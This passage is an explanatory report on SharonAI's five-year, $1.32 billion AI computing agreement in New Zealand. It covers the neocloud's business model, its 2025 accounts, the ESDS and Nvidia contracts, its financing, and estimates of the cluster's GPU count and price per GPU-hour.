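# SharonAI's $1.32 Billion AI Computing Agreement in New Zealand

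## What SharonAI sells and how it began

On 16 July 2026 the Australian company SharonAI (also written Sharon AI) announced that an artificial intelligence laboratory would pay it $1.32 billion over five years for computing. The company did not name the laboratory. It expects to supply the service from data centers in New Zealand and to start earning revenue from the agreement in the first half of 2027. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Sharon AI seals USD $1.32 billion cloud deal in NZ* that the company was also withholding the data centers' location and their operator's name.

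SharonAI is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel and that developers use to train and run AI models. It installs Nvidia GPUs in other companies' buildings and sells access to them over a network, so some headlines were wrong to describe the agreement as SharonAI leasing out its data center. According to SharonAI Holdings' *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025 that the company filed with the US securities regulator in March 2026, the only data center on its books was a prefabricated unit valued at about $1.1 million. SharonAI had sold that unit early in 2025, repossessed it in June when the buyer defaulted, and was trying to sell it again.

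### From chip to customer

Nvidia makes the GPUs, and manufacturers such as Lenovo build them into servers. SharonAI buys the servers or leases them, usually for three to five years. It then rents space, power and cooling for them from a data center operator, an arrangement known as colocation, and its customers never handle the hardware. SharonAI's main operator in Australia is NEXTDC. According to NEXTDC's promotional case study, *Scaling Australia's Sovereign AI Cloud*, NEXTDC looks after the building, electricity, liquid cooling and outside connections, and SharonAI runs the GPU cloud.

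SharonAI is therefore both a tenant and a supplier. SharonAI Holdings reported that NEXTDC charges it monthly fees based on the kilowatts it has reserved, and that its colocation agreements generally run for five years without a right to cancel. SharonAI still owes much of the rent if it doesn't find customers.

SharonAI rents data center space and buys chips, and its own work is mostly making many GPUs operate as one machine. Training a large model means splitting the calculation across hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so one slow link holds up the rest. A group of GPUs networked this way is called a cluster. SharonAI builds its clusters to Nvidia's reference design, in which the network for the full planned size is installed before the GPUs. A cluster can therefore have very few chips for some time, as happened in Melbourne. Software on the cluster lets customers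 reserve whole servers or smaller virtual ones. Nvidia and SharonAI use the term "AI factory" for a data center installation built around a large group of GPUs.

### How this differs from a lease and from ordinary cloud services

By contrast, Hut 8, a cryptocurrency miner that has moved into data center development, signed a real lease in May 2026. It agreed to lease out a new AI facility in Texas for 15 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center for at Least $9.8 Billion* (2026). A landlord of this kind normally provides the building, power supply and cooling, and the tenant brings the computers. A neocloud supplies the computers itself, and they are the larger expense. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a briefing by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, puts the cost of building an AI data center at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for the shell, and $21 million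 to $31 million with GPUs and servers included.

The computers also age much faster than the building. SharonAI expects a GPU to earn money for about six years, and its accounts write off computer equipment over two to five years. This partly explains why its model customer contract lasts three to five years, while Hut 8 could sign one for fifteen.

General cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft sell storage, databases and ordinary computing alongside GPUs, and a customer can typically rent a machine for just an afternoon. SharonAI also earned most of its early revenue from on-demand use, some of it through online marketplaces that pool GPUs from many owners. But GPUs rented on demand earn nothing while idle. SharonAI has since moved its sales effort to take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. This income is also far easier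 to borrow against.

SharonAI has not named its New Zealand customer, so outsiders can't judge how safe the payments are. Landlords and GPU suppliers often withhold customers' names. Hut 8 declined to identify its tenant. Firmus, an Australian company like SharonAI, declined to name the customer in a multibillion-dollar contract for about 18,400 Nvidia GPUs in Melbourne, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026).

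### Megawatts, GPU-hours and contract value

Electricity limits how many GPUs a building can hold, so the industry measures data centers in megawatts of power instead of floor space. SharonAI Holdings planned 2 megawatts (MW) for a group of 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, or about 2 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it. For NEXTDC's sites, SharonAI quotes a ratio of total power to computing power between 1.10 and 1.5, which means cooling and other overheads add 10% to 50% to the power the machines use.

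If a neocloud arranges to use 5 MW in another company's data center, its secured capacity is 5 MW. If a customer then agrees to pay for 1,000 GPUs for five years, and those GPUs need 2 MW, the neocloud has 2 MW of contracted capacity and 3 MW left to sell.

Sellers usually quote prices per GPU-hour, meaning one GPU available for one hour. Suppose the price is $2. A year has 8,760 hours, so over the whole term the customer owes:

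1,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 5 years × $2 = $87.6 million

That sum is the total contract value, or about $17.5 million a year. Under take-or-pay, the customer owes all of it even if the GPUs are idle half the time. An on-demand customer with the same usage would pay about $8.8 million a year. At signing, the neocloud has earned none of the $87.6 million and still has to pay for the chips, space and electricity.

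"Secured" is the loosest of these words. SharonAI's annual report listed up to 54 MW at NEXTDC's sites and described 1.6 MW of that as operational. Starting dates and set-up fees for 40 MW of the total were still subject to agreement, according to the notes to the accounts. The notes call those 40 MW "contracted capacity", meaning power that SharonAI rents from NEXTDC, but this report uses the term only for power that customers have agreed to pay SharonAI for.

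### From file storage to GPUs

The people behind SharonAI are James Manning, Andrew Leece and Nicholas Hughes-Jones. Manning founded Mawson Infrastructure Group, a Nasdaq-listed developer of digital infrastructure, and ran it until May 2023. Hughes-Jones was Mawson's chief commercial officer. Leece moved from Macquarie Bank to an online aircraft sales and finance business before SharonAI. The company's Australian staff work from an office in North Sydney.

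They set up SharonAI, Inc. in Delaware in February 2024 as a holding company, and it soon absorbed businesses in which they already had stakes. The most important was Distributed Storage Solutions, which Leece had run since 2021 and which SharonAI took over in June 2024. The business stored data on Filecoin, a network that pays storage providers in its own cryptocurrency. The purchase brought in an operating team and dealings with Nvidia and Lenovo. It also added $18.0 million of goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. At the end of 2024, that goodwill made up more than half of SharonAI's $32.1 million in total assets.

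SharonAI moved into GPUs in the second half of 2024, when it acquired 192 of Nvidia's L40S chips, and decided to expand based on the results. Nvidia certified it as an Nvidia Cloud Partner that December, after tests on older models. SharonAI's announcement of its 2025 results gives the same date. Partners must show that they can build to Nvidia's designs. In return, they see its product plans and a supply forecast 12 to 18 months ahead, get easier access to new chips, and receive some customer referrals. SharonAI said it was one of three such partners operating in Australia.

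Nvidia is SharonAI's partner but holds no equity in the company and never was a strategic shareholder, according to AllMind's *SharonAI Holdings corrects statement on NVIDIA shareholding in annual report*. SharonAI's annual report had listed Nvidia as a "strategic shareholder", but the company later withdrew the statement.

In March 2025 SharonAI announced a "Supercluster" of more than 1,000 GPUs at M3, a NEXTDC data center in Melbourne, and in June it shut down the Filecoin business to concentrate on GPUs. Progress at M3 was slower than the name suggests. During 2025 the company installed the cluster's network and acquired 16 H200 GPUs, which it used mainly for tests and customer trials. The plan called for 1,016. SharonAI Holdings gave this count of its whole fleet, spread over several Australian sites:

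| Nvidia model | Year of release | In service on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A40 | 2020 | 43 |
| L40S | 2022 | 192 |
| H100 | 2022 | 160 |
| H200 | 2024 | 16 |
| Total | | 411 |

The annual report also mentions more than 500 B200 GPUs at M3. The year-end count includes no B200s and, according to another passage, they come online in the first half of 2026, so they were not part of the 2025 fleet.

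### The Texas venture

For most of 2025 SharonAI was also pursuing a very different business, data center development. In January it formed a joint venture, Texas Critical Data Centers, with New Era Helium, a gas company that later became New Era Energy & Digital. Each side held half. They planned a 250 MW data center in the Permian Basin of western Texas, supplied directly by a gas-fired power plant next door. As a developer, SharonAI would have had to finance land, construction and power generation before any customer paid.

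SharonAI left the venture before the site was built. By the end of 2025 it had invested $3.4 million, and on 19 December it signed a binding term sheet to sell its half to New Era for $70 million. Only part of the price was cash. The rest was New Era shares and a secured convertible promissory note, a loan that the lender may exchange for shares on set terms. At the end of the year SharonAI had received a deposit of $150,000. It described the sale as a move to being purely a neocloud "for the immediate term", which leaves open a return to development.

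### The accounts for 2025

SharonAI's revenue rose from $0.44 million in 2024 to $1.57 million in 2025. GPU rental brought in $1.44 million of the 2025 total, and Filecoin nearly all the rest. If all 411 GPUs had been available for the whole year, the rental income would work out at about 40 cents per GPU-hour. The true figure is higher because the company added chips during the year, but this was still a small business with a good deal of older hardware. Delivering the service cost $1.47 million, which left a gross profit of about $100,000. Averaged over its five years, the New Zealand contract is worth roughly 170 times SharonAI's 2025 revenue each year.

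The net loss was $39.8 million, and most of it had little to do with renting out GPUs. In December 2025 SharonAI borrowed $103.4 million through convertible notes. These would convert into shares at a discount when the company made its public offering, so they were worth more to the lenders than the sum lent. SharonAI had chosen to carry the notes at fair value, which it put at $129.4 million, and it had to book the $26.0 million difference as a loss although no cash left the company. The operating loss, a better guide to the business, was $13.8 million. That included $12.1 million of selling and administrative costs, raised by the fees for issuing the notes and by legal and audit work. Operations used $2.6 million in cash.

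The company also disclosed a material weakness in its controls over accounting for complex financial instruments, which include these notes. The results have not changed since, and edgar.tools' *SharonAI Holdings Inc*, which draws on an annual report filed on 1 July 2026, shows the same figures.

SharonAI had meanwhile gone public by merging with Roth CH Acquisition Co., a listed shell company, and its shares began trading over the counter on 18 December 2025. With the money from the notes, it ended the year with $71.1 million in cash and could order 2,024 newer GPUs, nearly five times as many as it already had. It signed its first major customer contract in January 2026.

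## January to June 2026: customers, capacity and capital

SharonAI's revenue remained very small in the first half of 2026. It was $0.29 million in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *SharonAI Holdings, Inc. Class A Common Stock Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and $1.9 million in the second, according to Webull's *SharonAI Shares Rally as Nvidia Deal Overshadows a Messy Earnings Quarter*. Yet by the end of June it held contracts worth about $7.1 billion and had raised roughly $2.2 billion of capital since December. The signed contracts gave investors something to finance, and the investors' money let SharonAI order hardware to offer to the next customer.

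### The Nasdaq listing and the first customers

Manning, SharonAI's chairman, took over as chief executive in January. In February the company moved from over-the-counter trading to the Nasdaq exchange and raised $125 million. The investment bank Lucid Capital Markets ran the offering, and Sharon AI (2026) named the investment firms Oaktree Capital Management and Two Seas Capital as lead investors. SharonAI also finished selling its half of the Texas venture for about $74 million, slightly more than the price in December's term sheet. The sale brought a very good return on a small investment and didn't dilute shareholders.

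Two other sources of money were much less certain. In January SharonAI announced that USD.AI, a lending scheme funded by issuing crypto tokens, had approved a loan of up to $500 million, subject to final documents. SharonAI also listed a facility of up to $200 million from the investment firm Digital Alpha, which would take a share of revenue in return. The bank Cantor Fitzgerald counted the whole USD.AI loan when it estimated in April that SharonAI had access to $795 million. According to *SharonAI (SHAZ)*, a report by the New York firm Bleecker Street Research, USD.AI then had only about $284 million available to lend to all its borrowers. Funds affiliated with Bleecker Street profit if SharonAI's shares fall.

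The first two contracts were small compared with the third. Canva, the Australian maker of online design software, signed a master services agreement in February. Manning told analysts that the contract wasn't financially material in its current form, and presented it as a demonstration of the platform. In March SharonAI signed GMI Cloud, a US provider of computing for running trained AI models. SharonAI later valued its contracts with Canva, GMI Cloud and its next customer, ESDS, at a combined $1.3 billion. ESDS accounts for $1.25 billion of that, which leaves roughly $50 million for the other two.

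### ESDS, and whether it can pay

ESDS Software Solutions runs data centers and cloud services from Nashik, India. On 1 April SharonAI announced that ESDS would pay $1.25 billion over five years for a cluster of about 8,200 GPUs in an Australian data center. The GPUs are Nvidia B300s, a newer model than the B200. SharonAI expected revenue from the deal to begin in the third quarter of 2026. The average payment of $250 million a year is about 160 times what SharonAI earned in 2025.

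The contract is take-or-pay, and ESDS may extend it by up to two years. ESDS must decide during the fourth year whether to extend into a sixth. Manning said he wanted the same clause in other contracts because he expects GPUs to bring higher prices earlier in their lives and would rather settle a renewal before prices fall.

Bleecker Street published its attack at the start of May, arguing mainly that ESDS is too small. In the year to March 2025, ESDS had revenue of $39.9 million and a net profit of $5.8 million, so the annual payment would be more than six times its revenue. ESDS must also provide $140 million in letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay if the customer doesn't, but its total assets were $69.5 million. Bleecker Street also doubted that ESDS had any use for the cluster. ESDS advertises that Indian data should stay in India, and central bank rules require payment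 data from its many banking customers to be stored there.

The argument about size is stronger because the figures come from ESDS's own annual report. Indian storage rules prevent ESDS from moving its banks' payment data to Australia, but not from renting GPUs to other customers. ESDS would probably have to do that because its existing business could not cover the payments, and Bleecker Street found no disclosed customers in Australia. The letters of credit would help SharonAI if a bank issued them in full, but their $140 million would cover less than seven months of average payments.

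Bennett (2026) reported in the *Australian Financial Review* that SharonAI dismissed the claim that ESDS couldn't afford the contract. Manning laughed off questions about the report at an investor conference that week, according to Capital Brief's *Sharon AI steps up charm offensive as it navigates uncertain territory*. Neither response establishes whether ESDS could afford the contract. The question mattered to investors because 76% of the broker Compass Point's $50 target for SharonAI's shares came from ESDS.

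Bleecker Street also brought up Manning's record at Mawson, where he repeatedly raised targets for bitcoin mining capacity that the company did not reach.

### May: a second large contract, and New Zealand

In late April SharonAI agreed to borrow $350 million from Oaktree, Two Seas and other investors through convertible notes. The notes pay 6% interest a year and fall due in 2031. Lenders can convert them into shares at 20% above the market price at the time of the deal, so converting is profitable only if the shares rise by more than that.

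The notes would close only if SharonAI signed a binding customer contract for at least 4,068 GPUs at its Sydney S6 project, and the founders had to promise not to sell their shares before the end of March 2027. Bleecker Street took the contract requirement as a sign that the ESDS deal was not enough to support the borrowing. But the requirement may simply reflect the common practice of tying a loan to the project it finances, since it names a particular project.

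On 14 May SharonAI announced a five-year contract worth about $950 million with an unnamed global technology company. SharonAI planned to supply the customer from several NEXTDC data centers in Australia in two stages, with revenue from the first starting by the end of the third quarter and from the second by the end of the fourth. Manning said the next day that the notes would close early the following week. The timing suggests that this contract met the lenders' condition.

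Total contract value had passed $2.2 billion. Manning forecast that SharonAI would be earning revenue at a rate of at least $470 million a year by the end of 2026. ESDS and the technology company would together pay about $440 million a year, so the forecast allowed for almost no delay with either customer.

SharonAI also raised its figure for secured capacity, from 54 MW in January to 70 MW around the time of the ESDS contract. In May it announced 100 MW, to come into use during 2026 and early 2027. When an analyst asked whether all of it would be under contract and running by early 2027, Manning answered that it would be signed. Bleecker Street estimated that SharonAI had connected about 2 MW of power that spring.

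New Zealand first came up as a source of supply on this call. Manning said some of the extra 30 MW was in Australia and some in New Zealand, without giving the split, and that the company was considering which customers would suit this capacity. SharonAI was therefore looking for customers for New Zealand capacity at least two months before it announced the $1.32 billion agreement. When an analyst asked about countries further afield, Manning replied that the company would stay in its region, where he said demand for GPUs far exceeded supply.

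SharonAI had a single block of 40 MW coming at M2, a NEXTDC data center in Melbourne. On the same call, Manning said he expected it to go to one large customer, either a big cloud provider or an AI developer.

### How the Nvidia agreement works

In June SharonAI signed a six-year agreement with Nvidia. Sharon AI described it as a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model". It works as follows:

1. SharonAI arranges up to 72 MW of data center capacity in Australia and buys up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs. Nvidia earns its usual revenue on the hardware.
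2. Nvidia guarantees SharonAI a minimum price for that capacity for six years.
3. SharonAI rents the GPUs to startups, enterprises and university researchers, at the best price it can get.
4. SharonAI keeps the whole of the minimum price. If a customer pays more, SharonAI and Nvidia share the difference.

Suppose the minimum is $2 per GPU-hour and the two companies split anything above it equally. Both figures are invented. For 1,000 GPUs, the guarantee is then worth $17.5 million a year:

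| Per year, in millions | No customer | Customer pays $2 | Customer pays $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $0 | $17.5 | $26.3 |
| Nvidia pays under the guarantee | $17.5 | $0 | $0 |
| Nvidia receives from the rental | $0 | $0 | $4.4 |
| SharonAI keeps | $17.5 | $17.5 | $21.9 |

SharonAI gives up half of the gain above $2 and in exchange earns at least $17.5 million, as long as the GPUs work. Manning complained in August that people had misunderstood the agreement. In Sharon AI's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), he called the guaranteed price "a floor, not a ceiling" and said he expected to rent out a significant part of the capacity at a higher price.

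The contract is worth up to $4.88 billion, or a little over $800 million a year. That figure assumes SharonAI installs all 40,000 GPUs and rents them at the guaranteed rate. SharonAI also calls it minimum revenue because the GPUs could rent for more. The implied price per GPU-hour is a useful comparison for the New Zealand agreement.

Nvidia's guarantee depends on SharonAI's performance. Mitchell reported that SharonAI must buy, install and operate the clusters, then meet requirements for availability and repairs. It must also find the financing. The guarantee covers the risk that customers don't come or won't pay enough. SharonAI bears the loss if a building is late or the machines fail.

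Six years is a generous term because Nvidia is promising a minimum income for nearly the whole working life of the chips. ESDS and the technology company committed to five years.

The agreement immediately raised SharonAI's secured capacity from 100 MW to 132 MW. The company said that customers had contracted for 102 MW of this, but that figure included 72 MW backed by Nvidia, for which SharonAI still had to find users. Other customers had taken only about 30 MW.

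The total also rose by only 32 MW although the agreement covers 72 MW, so at least 40 MW must have come from capacity that SharonAI had already announced, probably the block at M2. In August Manning described the Nvidia program as reselling space in Melbourne. The large single customer he had hoped for in May seems to have been Nvidia, as guarantor.

Nvidia accounted for more than two thirds of the value of SharonAI's contracts at the end of June. By November its share had fallen to about half, or $4.88 billion of about $9.6 billion, according to *What Does Sharon AI Do?* (Sean, 2026).

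### Nvidia as guarantor of its own sales

Nvidia presented the arrangement on 1 July as a new business model, with SharonAI and Firmus among the first partners. Nvidia argued that young AI companies had struggled to get computing because even their long-term commitments did not persuade lenders. A bank that finances GPUs for a startup has to believe that the startup will still be paying years later, but with the guarantee it can rely on Nvidia instead. Manning said that lenders view the agreement very favorably because they can put the minimum revenue straight into their models.

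Jander (2026), in *What's Up with NVIDIA's Latest Financial Model?*, described a further benefit for small customers. Neoclouds have insisted on long contracts to support their own borrowing. If Nvidia's backing gets them better terms from creditors, they can offer shorter contracts to companies that have cash but can't buy the infrastructure. SharonAI showed little sign of this by August, when Manning expected the great majority of the Nvidia-backed capacity to be sold under take-or-pay contracts of three to five years. He said the customers themselves wanted long terms.

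The objection is that Nvidia is underwriting demand for its own chips. A large order from a neocloud is normally evidence that customers want to rent the GPUs, or at least that the neocloud and its lenders think so and will lose money if they are wrong. When Nvidia covers much of that loss, the order is weaker evidence of demand, but Nvidia still records the sale.

SharonAI's agreement was not the first of this kind. Jander cites a reported agreement that Nvidia will pay up to $6.3 billion through 2032 if CoreWeave, a large US neocloud, can't sell a specified amount of GPU capacity. Nvidia has also invested in CoreWeave and in OpenAI, which uses CoreWeave's computers. Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia's money or credit helps pay for Nvidia's products.

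Until then Nvidia had mostly helped its customers by investing in them, for instance with $30 billion for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to take a cut of AI cloud revenue* described the new model as the reverse. Nvidia now lends its credit, which costs it nothing at the start and may never cost it anything. The article also noted that SharonAI had promised parts of its income to both Nvidia and Digital Alpha, although Bleecker Street had written in the spring that the parties had not yet executed the Digital Alpha facility.

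Nvidia's shares fell on the day it announced the model. The drop is poor evidence about the model because Bloomberg reported the same day that Meta was preparing to sell computing to outsiders, which some investors took as a sign that the biggest buyers had bought too many chips. The worry returned within weeks, when Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering supporting the financing of a huge OpenAI data center, that Nvidia's shares had dropped 4.5%, and that such ties could create risks for the whole financial system. In August, Nvidia and six financial institutions launched platforms meant to attract more than $500 billion of outside funding for AI infrastructure, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia* (2026).

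Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the concerns about circular deals "ridiculous". He argues that AI companies can't earn revenue without computing, so more computing brings more revenue. If he is right about demand, most of the concerns won't apply, because SharonAI will rent its GPUs above the minimum, Nvidia will pay nothing under the guarantee, and a group of smaller AI companies will have got computing that banks would not have financed.

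Manning's account of the market supports Huang. He said in August that customers had asked about hundreds of thousands of GB300s, compared with the 40,000 in the program. But SharonAI was selling those GPUs, and an inquiry doesn't commit a customer to buy. The guarantee matters most if rental prices collapse during the six years, and in that case Nvidia would owe money to several neoclouds just as its own chip sales were falling. The arrangement moves the risk of weak demand from SharonAI's lenders to Nvidia's shareholders. This is clearly a good trade for SharonAI, and Nvidia is a far safer payer than ESDS.

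### The June placement

SharonAI raised $1.6 billion in June through a private placement, a sale to selected investors instead of the public. About $900 million came from shares and pre-funded warrants, which are rights to receive shares paid for almost entirely in advance. The other $700 million came from convertible notes that pay 4.75% annual interest and fall due in 2032. BriefGlance's *Sharon AI Secures $1.6 Billion Financing to Expand AI Factories in Asia-Pacific* named Oaktree and Situational Awareness L.P., an AI-focused fund, as the lead investors.

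| Date | Source of money | Amount in millions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Convertible notes | $103 |
| February 2026 | Nasdaq listing | $125 |
| First months of 2026 | Sale of the Texas stake | $74 |
| Agreed April 2026 | Convertible notes, 6%, due 2031 | $350 |
| June 2026 | Shares and pre-funded warrants | $900 |
| June 2026 | Convertible notes, 4.75%, due 2032 | $700 |
| Total | | $2,252 |

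Even without the loan from USD.AI or the money from Digital Alpha, the total matches the figure of about $2.2 billion that Manning gave in August, so neither source seems to have contributed much, if anything. Bleecker Street's doubts about those two facilities were reasonable, but by the end of June SharonAI had raised far more elsewhere.

The Nvidia agreement probably made a placement of this size possible. SharonAI said it would use the proceeds to support the agreement, and it borrowed at a lower rate in June than in April, although a change in the share price or conversion terms could also explain the drop. The placement did not cover the full cost of deployment. Manning had put that cost at about $39 million per megawatt, which comes to $2.8 billion for the Nvidia capacity alone.

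Interest on SharonAI's notes from April and June comes to about $54 million a year, roughly 35 times the company's 2025 revenue. SharonAI must also repay the $1.05 billion principal unless the lenders convert it into shares.

Nvidia's guarantee applies only to the Australian capacity, so it gives the New Zealand agreement no direct protection. It did help SharonAI find customers. Manning said the program had "put us on the map globally" and introduced the company to buyers it had not known before. At the end of June, SharonAI still had 30 MW of secured capacity to sell.

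## July 2026: the New Zealand agreement and what its figures imply

By the middle of July SharonAI had 16 MW of secured capacity left to sell, down from 30 MW at the end of June. It had announced only one contract in between, for computing in New Zealand.

SharonAI announced the five-year, $1.32 billion agreement with a "global" AI laboratory in a short press release on 16 July. *Sharon AI signs billion-dollar cloud agreement* (Gliddon, 2026) put the value at A$1.88 billion. The agreement was SharonAI's second-largest contract, smaller than the Nvidia agreement and slightly larger than the $1.25 billion ESDS contract.

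SharonAI expects revenue to start over the first two quarters of 2027. The average payment is $264 million a year, or $66 million a quarter. A start spread over two quarters probably means the customer will take the cluster in parts and pay for each part as it goes live. If SharonAI keeps this schedule, the contract should bring in between $132 million and $264 million in 2027, depending on how much of the cluster is ready early in the year.

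On Sharon AI's second-quarter earnings call in August, Manning described the agreement as take-or-pay, a term the July release had not used. He also said the contract includes 10 petabytes of storage for every 1,000 GPUs. The usual design has 3. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and AI developers use this storage for training data and for the copies of a model they save during training.

The extra storage also complicates the building. Manning said storage machines traditionally need air cooling, so SharonAI has to fit them alongside GPU systems that mostly use liquid cooling.

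### What SharonAI withheld

SharonAI did not name the laboratory in July or on the August call. The company described it only as "global" and, in Manning's words, "another AI native", an industry term for a company built on AI from the start. That could mean a very rich developer or a startup with a year's cash. The size of the commitment doesn't show which it is, since ESDS promised almost as much with annual revenue of about $40 million.

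SharonAI withheld the location and the data center operator's name. It also withheld how much power the contract will use and the number of GPUs, as Mitchell noted, and the type of GPU, as Converge Digest's *Sharon AI Lands US$1.32 Billion Contract for New Zealand AI Factory* (2026) pointed out. The number of buildings is unclear too. SharonAI wrote in July of "data center infrastructure in New Zealand", and Manning spoke in August of "our first New Zealand facility".

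SharonAI also filed a Form 8-K, which US companies use to report important events to the securities regulator, on 16 July, the morning of the announcement. MarketBeat's *SharonAI Holdings, Inc. Class A Common Stock (SHAZ) 10K Form* (2026) lists the filing at 7:17 a.m. Four days later, Mitchell still described the customer, operator, location and size as undisclosed, so the filing seems to have added little on those points.

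SharonAI had disclosed much more about ESDS in April. Capital Brief's *Sharon AI shares surge on USD1.25b GPU cloud deal, Canva customer reveal* drew on the company's filings for the delivery deadline, the amount of storage and the guarantees ESDS had to provide.

| Term | ESDS | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | ESDS Software Solutions | "Global" AI laboratory |
| Value and length | $1.25 billion, five years | $1.32 billion, five years |
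| GPUs | About 8,200 B300s | Not disclosed |
| Storage | 17.8 petabytes | 10 petabytes per 1,000 GPUs |
| Data center operator | NEXTDC | Not disclosed |
| Timing | Delivery by 16 September 2026 | Revenue from the first and second quarters of 2027 |
| Security for payment | $140 million in letters of credit or bank guarantees | Not disclosed |
| Option to extend | Up to two years | Not disclosed |

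Bleecker Street could attack the ESDS contract because it could look up the customer and read its annual report. Nobody can do this for the New Zealand customer, which is unnamed. The disclosure also doesn't mention security for payment, an omission that matters nearly as much as the missing name. A take-or-pay clause gives SharonAI a legal claim, but that claim is worth little if the customer runs out of money, unless a bank or parent company has guaranteed payment.

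Manning's August remarks narrow down the type of GPU. He said SharonAI had not yet started pricing Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, so the New Zealand contract almost certainly covers the current one. That leaves the B300, which usually comes in servers of eight GPUs, and the GB300, which combines GPUs of the same generation with Nvidia's own CPUs in liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs. Just after mentioning the New Zealand contract's storage, Manning talked about attaching such equipment to "our GB environment". This points to the GB300, although he may have been describing SharonAI's designs in general.

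### Why the New Zealand site is not 132 MW

SharonAI ended its July announcement with figures for the whole company: 132 MW of capacity, 116 MW of it contracted, and more than 62,000 Nvidia GPUs that it expects to deploy by mid-2027. Some readers thought these figures described the New Zealand site. *SharonAI сдаст мощности своего ИИ ЦОД Новой Зеландии за $1,32 млрд* (2026), from the Russian outlet ServerNews, reported that the New Zealand data center would have a total capacity of 132 MW and house the 62,000 GPUs. The headline roughly means that SharonAI will rent out the capacity of its own New Zealand AI data center.

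ServerNews relied on a Converge Digest article, which had the totals right and said SharonAI would deploy the GPUs "across its infrastructure". But the article also used the phrase "New Zealand AI Factory" and later listed 132 MW of "AI Factory capacity" without giving a location, so the mistake is understandable.

SharonAI had reported the same 132 MW in June, before it announced any customer in New Zealand. Nvidia's program accounts for 72 MW of the total and up to 40,000 of the GPUs, all in Australia. ESDS's 8,200 GPUs are also going to Australia, which leaves about 14,000 for all other customers in both countries.

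New Zealand's share of the power must also be well below 132 MW. Only part of the 30 MW SharonAI added in May was in New Zealand, and the 32 MW it added in June came with the Australian Nvidia agreement. Unless some of its earlier capacity was also in New Zealand, its total there in July was less than 30 MW.

SharonAI wrote that its company-wide capacity "is" 132 MW, but most of that was not yet running. Mitchell and the trade outlet The Tech Capital more accurately called it planned capacity. SharonAI also described the 116 MW as contracted to "end customers", but that figure included the 72 MW backed by Nvidia. Other customers had taken the remaining 44 MW.

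SharonAI uses data centers owned by partners, so the headline is also wrong to describe the deal as the company renting out its own. Manning said in August that using partners' existing buildings saves time and capital and avoids the risks of building from nothing. Sean adds that it avoids the long wait for new substations and power lines. SharonAI has to pay for the chips, space and electricity out of the $1.32 billion, so it will keep far less than a landlord would.

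Converge Digest also described the deal as expanding "sovereign AI" capacity, meaning computing that a country keeps within its own borders and under its own laws. The known terms give little support for this, since the buyer is a global laboratory and SharonAI has not said the cluster will serve anyone in New Zealand.

### Estimating the size of the cluster

The company-wide totals are still useful, because SharonAI published them both before and after the deal.

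| | June 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured capacity | 132 MW | 132 MW | None |
| Contracted capacity | 102 MW | 116 MW | 14 MW |
| GPUs planned by mid-2027 | More than 55,000 | More than 62,000 | About 7,000 |

Suppose that the New Zealand agreement accounts for the whole change. Then:

- Annual payment: $1.32 billion ÷ 5 = $264 million
- Power: 14,000 kilowatts ÷ 7,000 GPUs = 2 kilowatts per GPU
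- Price: $264 million ÷ (7,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours) = $4.31 per GPU-hour

Mitchell noted that SharonAI had not said how much of the increase came from New Zealand, but there are good reasons to think that nearly all of it did.

One is the list of contracts Manning gave in August. Canva, GMI Cloud and ESDS made up $1.3 billion, the technology company $950 million, Nvidia $4.88 billion, the New Zealand customer $1.32 billion and a new Australian customer $373 million. These add up to $8.82 billion, which matches Manning's total of roughly $8.8 billion. Another contract for 1,000 GPUs, at the price ESDS is paying, would have added about $150 million and brought the total close to $9 billion. SharonAI therefore probably didn't sign anything else of much size in those weeks.

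SharonAI may also have already counted some of the New Zealand GPUs in June's 55,000, in which case the cluster would be larger than 7,000. But June's total leaves little room for them. Nvidia's program and ESDS account for 48,200, and at ESDS's price, the technology company's $950 million would pay for about 6,200 more. Adding the 411 GPUs that SharonAI had at the end of 2025 brings the count to about 54,800, close to June's total, before including any for Canva or GMI Cloud. This is only a rough check, because the technology company may be paying a different price. Manning also said in August that SharonAI's target for mid-2027, which was 64,000 GPUs by then, represented contracted demand.

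Rounding is a bigger problem because, if SharonAI rounds down to the nearest thousand, "more than 55,000" could mean up to 55,999 and "more than 62,000" up to 62,999. The increase could then be anywhere between about 6,000 and 8,000. Mitchell described it as at least 7,000, but an increase from 55,900 to 62,100, for example, would be only 6,200.

| GPUs | Power per GPU, if 14 MW | Storage at 10 petabytes per 1,000 GPUs | Price per GPU-hour |
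|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2.3 kilowatts | 60 petabytes | $5.02 |
| 7,000 | 2.0 kilowatts | 70 petabytes | $4.31 |
| 8,000 | 1.8 kilowatts | 80 petabytes | $3.77 |

All three rows are physically plausible. SharonAI allowed 2 kilowatts per GPU when it planned its B200 cluster in Melbourne, and the Nvidia program works out at 1.8. A cluster with three times the usual storage might need a little more. The 14 MW is the difference between two rounded figures and could be anything from 13 to 15, so the power figures are too imprecise to determine which row is right.

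The August contract provides a test of the method because Manning disclosed its price. Mitchell (2026), in *Sharon AI signs USD $373 million cloud deal in Australia*, reported that it raised contracted capacity from 116 MW to 120 MW, and SharonAI's GPU target rose by about 2,000 at the same time. The same calculation gives $4.26 per GPU-hour, which is consistent with Manning's figure of "over $4". The match is encouraging but partly luck, since rounding affects the result much more for a contract this small.

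Manning also called the August price a record for both B300s and GB300s, so the New Zealand price should be lower, but the central estimate of $4.31 is slightly higher. Either the cluster has somewhat more than 7,000 GPUs, or part of the $1.32 billion pays for storage that Manning left out when he compared prices. At $4 per GPU-hour, the contract would cover about 7,500 GPUs. The number of GPUs is therefore more likely to be in the upper half of the range, from 7,000 to 8,000.

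### How the price compares

The same arithmetic gives a price for SharonAI's two other large contracts with a known number of GPUs.

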